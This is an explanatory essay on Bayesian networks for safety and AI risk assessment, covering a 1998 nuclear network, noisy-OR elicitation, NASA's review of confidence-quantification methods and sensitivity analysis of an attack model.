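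### A nuclear network with one difficult table

*Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues, 1998) describes a network of 28 variables for judging the specification of a nuclear plant's computer-based safety system. An assessor would normally observe 15 of the variables, such as the designers' reputation and the thoroughness of the verification reports.

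Exact inference was easy because the graph had only one loop, and observing a variable that the assessor would usually know broke that loop. The team computed the answers with standard software and also derived algebraic formulas for them.

One of the tables was much harder to fill in. The performance of the design process had three possible values and five parents, three with three values and two with two. The table therefore required two independent probabilities for each of 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations of parent values, or 216 numbers in total. A computer can handle a table of this size instantly, but the researchers feared that the expert would become confused and give inconsistent answers.

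They therefore asked the expert to rank the five parents by importance, then give probabilities for the 27 combinations of the top three, assuming that the other two had their most favourable values. This took 54 numbers. If either remaining parent had an unfavourable value, a formula moved a fraction k of the probability of "OK" and "good" to "unsatisfactory". With k = 0.4, for instance, probabilities of 20 per cent for unsatisfactory, 50 for OK and 30 for good become 52, 30 and 18. The team set 18 of these fractions, half of them at zero, so the whole table took 72 numbers instead of 216. The software still generated all 108 combinations and the graph kept all its arrows, so the shortcut did not reduce the computation.

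The researchers then ran the network on a series of observations ordered roughly from unfavourable to favourable. At one point, better observations raised the probability of an "awful" specification from 15 to 46 per cent. Littlewood and colleagues regard such a result as a reason to recheck the tables, which may reveal a mistake or an unnoticed consequence of the expert's beliefs. This result may not have been a mistake, because "awful" meant that the problems were obvious, while "unsatisfactory" meant that they were hard to identify.

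### When a simplification helps both experts and computers

The gap between the two burdens is larger for a variable with ten yes-or-no parents. Its full table has 1,024 rows, and experts must estimate a probability for each. A noisy-OR model needs eleven probabilities, one for each parent and one for the leak, which *Intelligent tutoring systems by Bayesian nets with noisy gates* (2024) treats as an extra parent. The experts in the ransomware study gave 50 estimates per round. At that rate, the full table would take more than 20 rounds.

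| Yes-or-no parents | Probabilities in a full table | Probabilities in a noisy-OR with a leak | Entries in a product over the variable and its parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 2,097,152 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 31 | about 2.1 billion |

For a single large table, elicitation is clearly a tighter limit than computation. Few experts would fill in a table for a node with ten parents, but a laptop can handle one for a node with twenty.

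A model can need few probabilities but a lot of computation when the same numbers apply to many components. Suppose 1,600 copies of an AI system form a 40-by-40 grid, and a fault can spread from each copy to the one on its right and the one below. A noisy-OR model needs only three probabilities: the chance that a fault starts by itself, the chance that it spreads right and the chance that it spreads down. But the width is at least 40, so plain variable elimination needs a product of about 2.2 trillion entries.

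According to *Towards an intelligent assessment system for evaluating the development of algorithmic thinking* (2025), noisy gates make both elicitation and inference easier. How much easier inference becomes depends on the software. A program that expands the eleven numbers into a full table still has to process 2,048 entries. One that uses a chain of small OR gates never has to handle more than three variables, or eight entries, at once, provided that nothing else links the causes.

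| Change to the model | Fewer numbers to elicit? | Less exact computation? |
|---|---|---|
| Use a noisy-OR instead of a full table | Yes | Only if the software uses the OR structure |
| Use one common cause instead of links between every pair of steps | Yes | Yes |
| Delete a weak arrow | Yes | Often |
| Fill in a table by formula, as in the nuclear network | Yes | No |
| Reuse one table for identical components | Yes | Usually not |
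| Split an AND gate into a chain | No | Yes |
| Find a better elimination order | No | Yes |

Removing links from the graph reduces both the number of estimates experts must make and the computation required. So does replacing a table with a rule that software can apply to one parent at a time. If a formula is used only to fill in a full table, experts have less to estimate but the computation is not reduced. Splitting an AND gate reduces only the computation, because experts never had to estimate the gate's zeros and ones.

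A noisy-OR does not suit every table. *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (2026) notes that such models commonly require each cause to have a distinct absent or baseline state, and the causes to act independently. "Staff competence", for example, has no obvious absent state. Eliciting a few rows and interpolating the others covers more kinds of relationship, but the choice of rows affects both the workload and the accuracy.

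The wording of the questions also affects the result. Suppose each of ten causes has a 0.1 chance of producing the effect by itself, and the leak is 0.05. With all ten present, the probability of the effect is 0.67. An expert asked how likely the effect is "when only this cause is present" should answer 0.145, because the leak is still active. If the analyst enters 0.145 as the strength of each cause, the model counts the leak eleven times and gives 0.80.

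### NASA's review of confidence calculations

Having every number a calculation needs does not guarantee a trustworthy result. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reviewed twelve methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Five used Bayesian networks, six used theories that represent uncertainty separately from belief, and one used weighted averages.

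Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each method's published example and looked for a variation that gave an implausible answer. Where possible they kept the original weights and rules, so that a defender of the method could not easily accuse them of misusing it. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third had an example that was hard to vary.

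One counterexample concerns a network from SERENE, a research project on safety assessment. In this network, safety depends on how often failures occur and how severe they are. Graydon and Holloway invented a good system and a bad one, each with four ways of failing:

| Failure | Good system: frequency | Good system: severity | Bad system: frequency | Bad system: severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10 |
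| 2 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | 10³ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 10³ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁵ |
| 4 | 10⁻³ | 10 | 10⁻³ | 10⁹ |

Both systems have the same four failure frequencies and the same four severities, but the worst failure is extremely rare in the good system and the most common one in the bad system. The risk is the sum of each failure's frequency times its severity, which is about 1 for the good system (the review prints 10) and about a million for the bad one. The network takes in the frequencies and severities as two separate distributions, so its inputs are identical for both systems and it rates them as equally safe. Multiplying the average frequency by the average severity, and then by four, gives a risk of about 250,000 for both.

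Exact inference cannot correct this, because the network leaves out the dependence between frequency and severity. A modeller could add a variable for the type of failure, with arrows to both. The width would stay at 2, so including the dependence would require almost no extra computation.

Only two of the twelve methods came with empirical evidence. One team tested its method on 31 master's students, but apparently used the same data to set the method's parameters. Another team surveyed 21 safety experts about its method. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway point out that such opinions do not measure accuracy.

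They also doubt that some of the methods could handle a full-sized argument, because the methods require so much work from the analyst. One method requires twelve variables, nine probabilities and a conditional probability table for every reasoning step, and an argument may have thousands of steps. They do not list the running time of inference as a problem.

Graydon and Holloway conclude that, without strong and direct evidence that the results are trustworthy, nobody can justify using these methods to decide which critical systems to deploy. They do not blame probability theory. Their counterexamples prove that a method can fail, but finding out how often it fails would take controlled experiments or historical studies.

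Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids the counterexamples, partly because assessors must reject an illogical argument before calculating confidence. In one network that NASA reviewed, confidence in safety fell only from 89.5 to 86.4 per cent when confidence in the completeness of the hazard list was cut from 85 to 0.1 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby would multiply confidence in the list by 90 per cent confidence in the rest of the argument, which gives 76.5 per cent before the cut and 0.09 per cent after it. These results are far more sensible, but they are not the direct evidence of accuracy that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

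### Precise answers from guessed numbers

Graydon and Holloway warn that readers can trust a judgment more when it is given as a number than when it is given in words. Workshop participants similarly worried that adding detail to AI risk models may give a "false sense of accuracy". Exact inference could make this worse. The five-step attack model gives a probability of harm of 0.05906, but most of those digits are meaningless if the inputs are guesses such as 0.1 and 0.9.

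Verbal descriptions of risk can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, where decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. As an opposite example, they give the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' concerns about seals in cold weather.

One reply to the objection is that exact computation removes one source of error, so anyone who doubts the answer can concentrate on the graph and the inputs. But it makes the headline figure only slightly more reliable when the inputs are as uncertain as those in the ransomware model.

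Exact inference is more useful for sensitivity analysis, where the analyst changes the inputs to see how the answer changes. The table shows the effect of changing one guess at a time in the five-step attack model, except that the chance of success changes for all five steps together.

| Guess | Original value | Range tried | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| C holds | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.030 to 0.118 |
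| A step succeeds if C holds | 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.033 to 0.077 |
| A step succeeds if C does not hold | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.0590 to 0.0593 |

The team should spend its experts' time on the first two guesses, since the third hardly affects the answer. Raising the third guess to 0.2 changes the answer by about 0.0003. Plain sampling could easily fail to show how small that effect is, because getting the standard error down to 0.0001 would take more than five million samples for each value tried. Changing all three guesses together gives a range of 0.016 to 0.155, and it would be more honest to publish that range than the single figure of 0.05906.

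Which guesses matter depends on the question. If an investigator learns that the first step succeeded and asks whether C holds, raising the third guess from 0.05 to 0.2 lowers the answer from 0.67 to 0.33.

This kind of analysis can also expose a weak point in a safety argument. In Bloomfield and Rushby's software-testing example, "what if" calculations drew attention to the procedure that decides whether a test result is correct, whose soundness was only an assumption in the written argument. But changing the numbers does not reveal an arrow missing from the network. Someone could vary every input to the SERENE network and still not discover that it treats the good and bad systems alike.

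A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* questions whether a detailed model is needed. The commenter expects better estimates from asking cybersecurity experts directly about the total risk, especially when the experts know more about an AI system than its benchmark scores show. A direct estimate is also a useful check on a model. If an expert puts the total risk at 1 per cent but their estimates for the individual steps imply 6 per cent, at least one of the judgments or the model's graph needs revising.

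### What expert judgment can settle

Littlewood and colleagues distinguish between a network that matches an expert's beliefs, beliefs that survive closer analysis, and beliefs that match the world. Exact inference helps with the first two because it lets the expert examine consequences that are hard to work out mentally, but only data can establish that the beliefs match the world.

For catastrophic AI risks, most of that data does not exist. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. For example, a trial could measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers with a task, and the team could compare the result with the experts' estimate for that step. Agreement between experts is weaker evidence. Graydon and Holloway want analysts who apply the same method to the same argument to get similar results, but they note that a method that always gives "medium" confidence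 would pass this test.

Experts may be able to judge the direction of an effect even when they can't put a number on it. Littlewood and colleagues suggest using such beliefs to fill in a table pessimistically. If an expert is sure only that better monitoring never makes an attack more likely to succeed, a modeller can look for the table that gives the highest risk and is still consistent with that belief. Exact inference would then give an upper limit on the risk, if the belief and the rest of the model are right.

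Experts can also report the main difficulties in their own work, which for the models reviewed here were mostly in obtaining and justifying the numbers. This does not show that future models will be easy to compute. Most current AI risk models assume independence, which keeps their graphs narrow, so their builders have had little occasion to reach the limits of exact inference.
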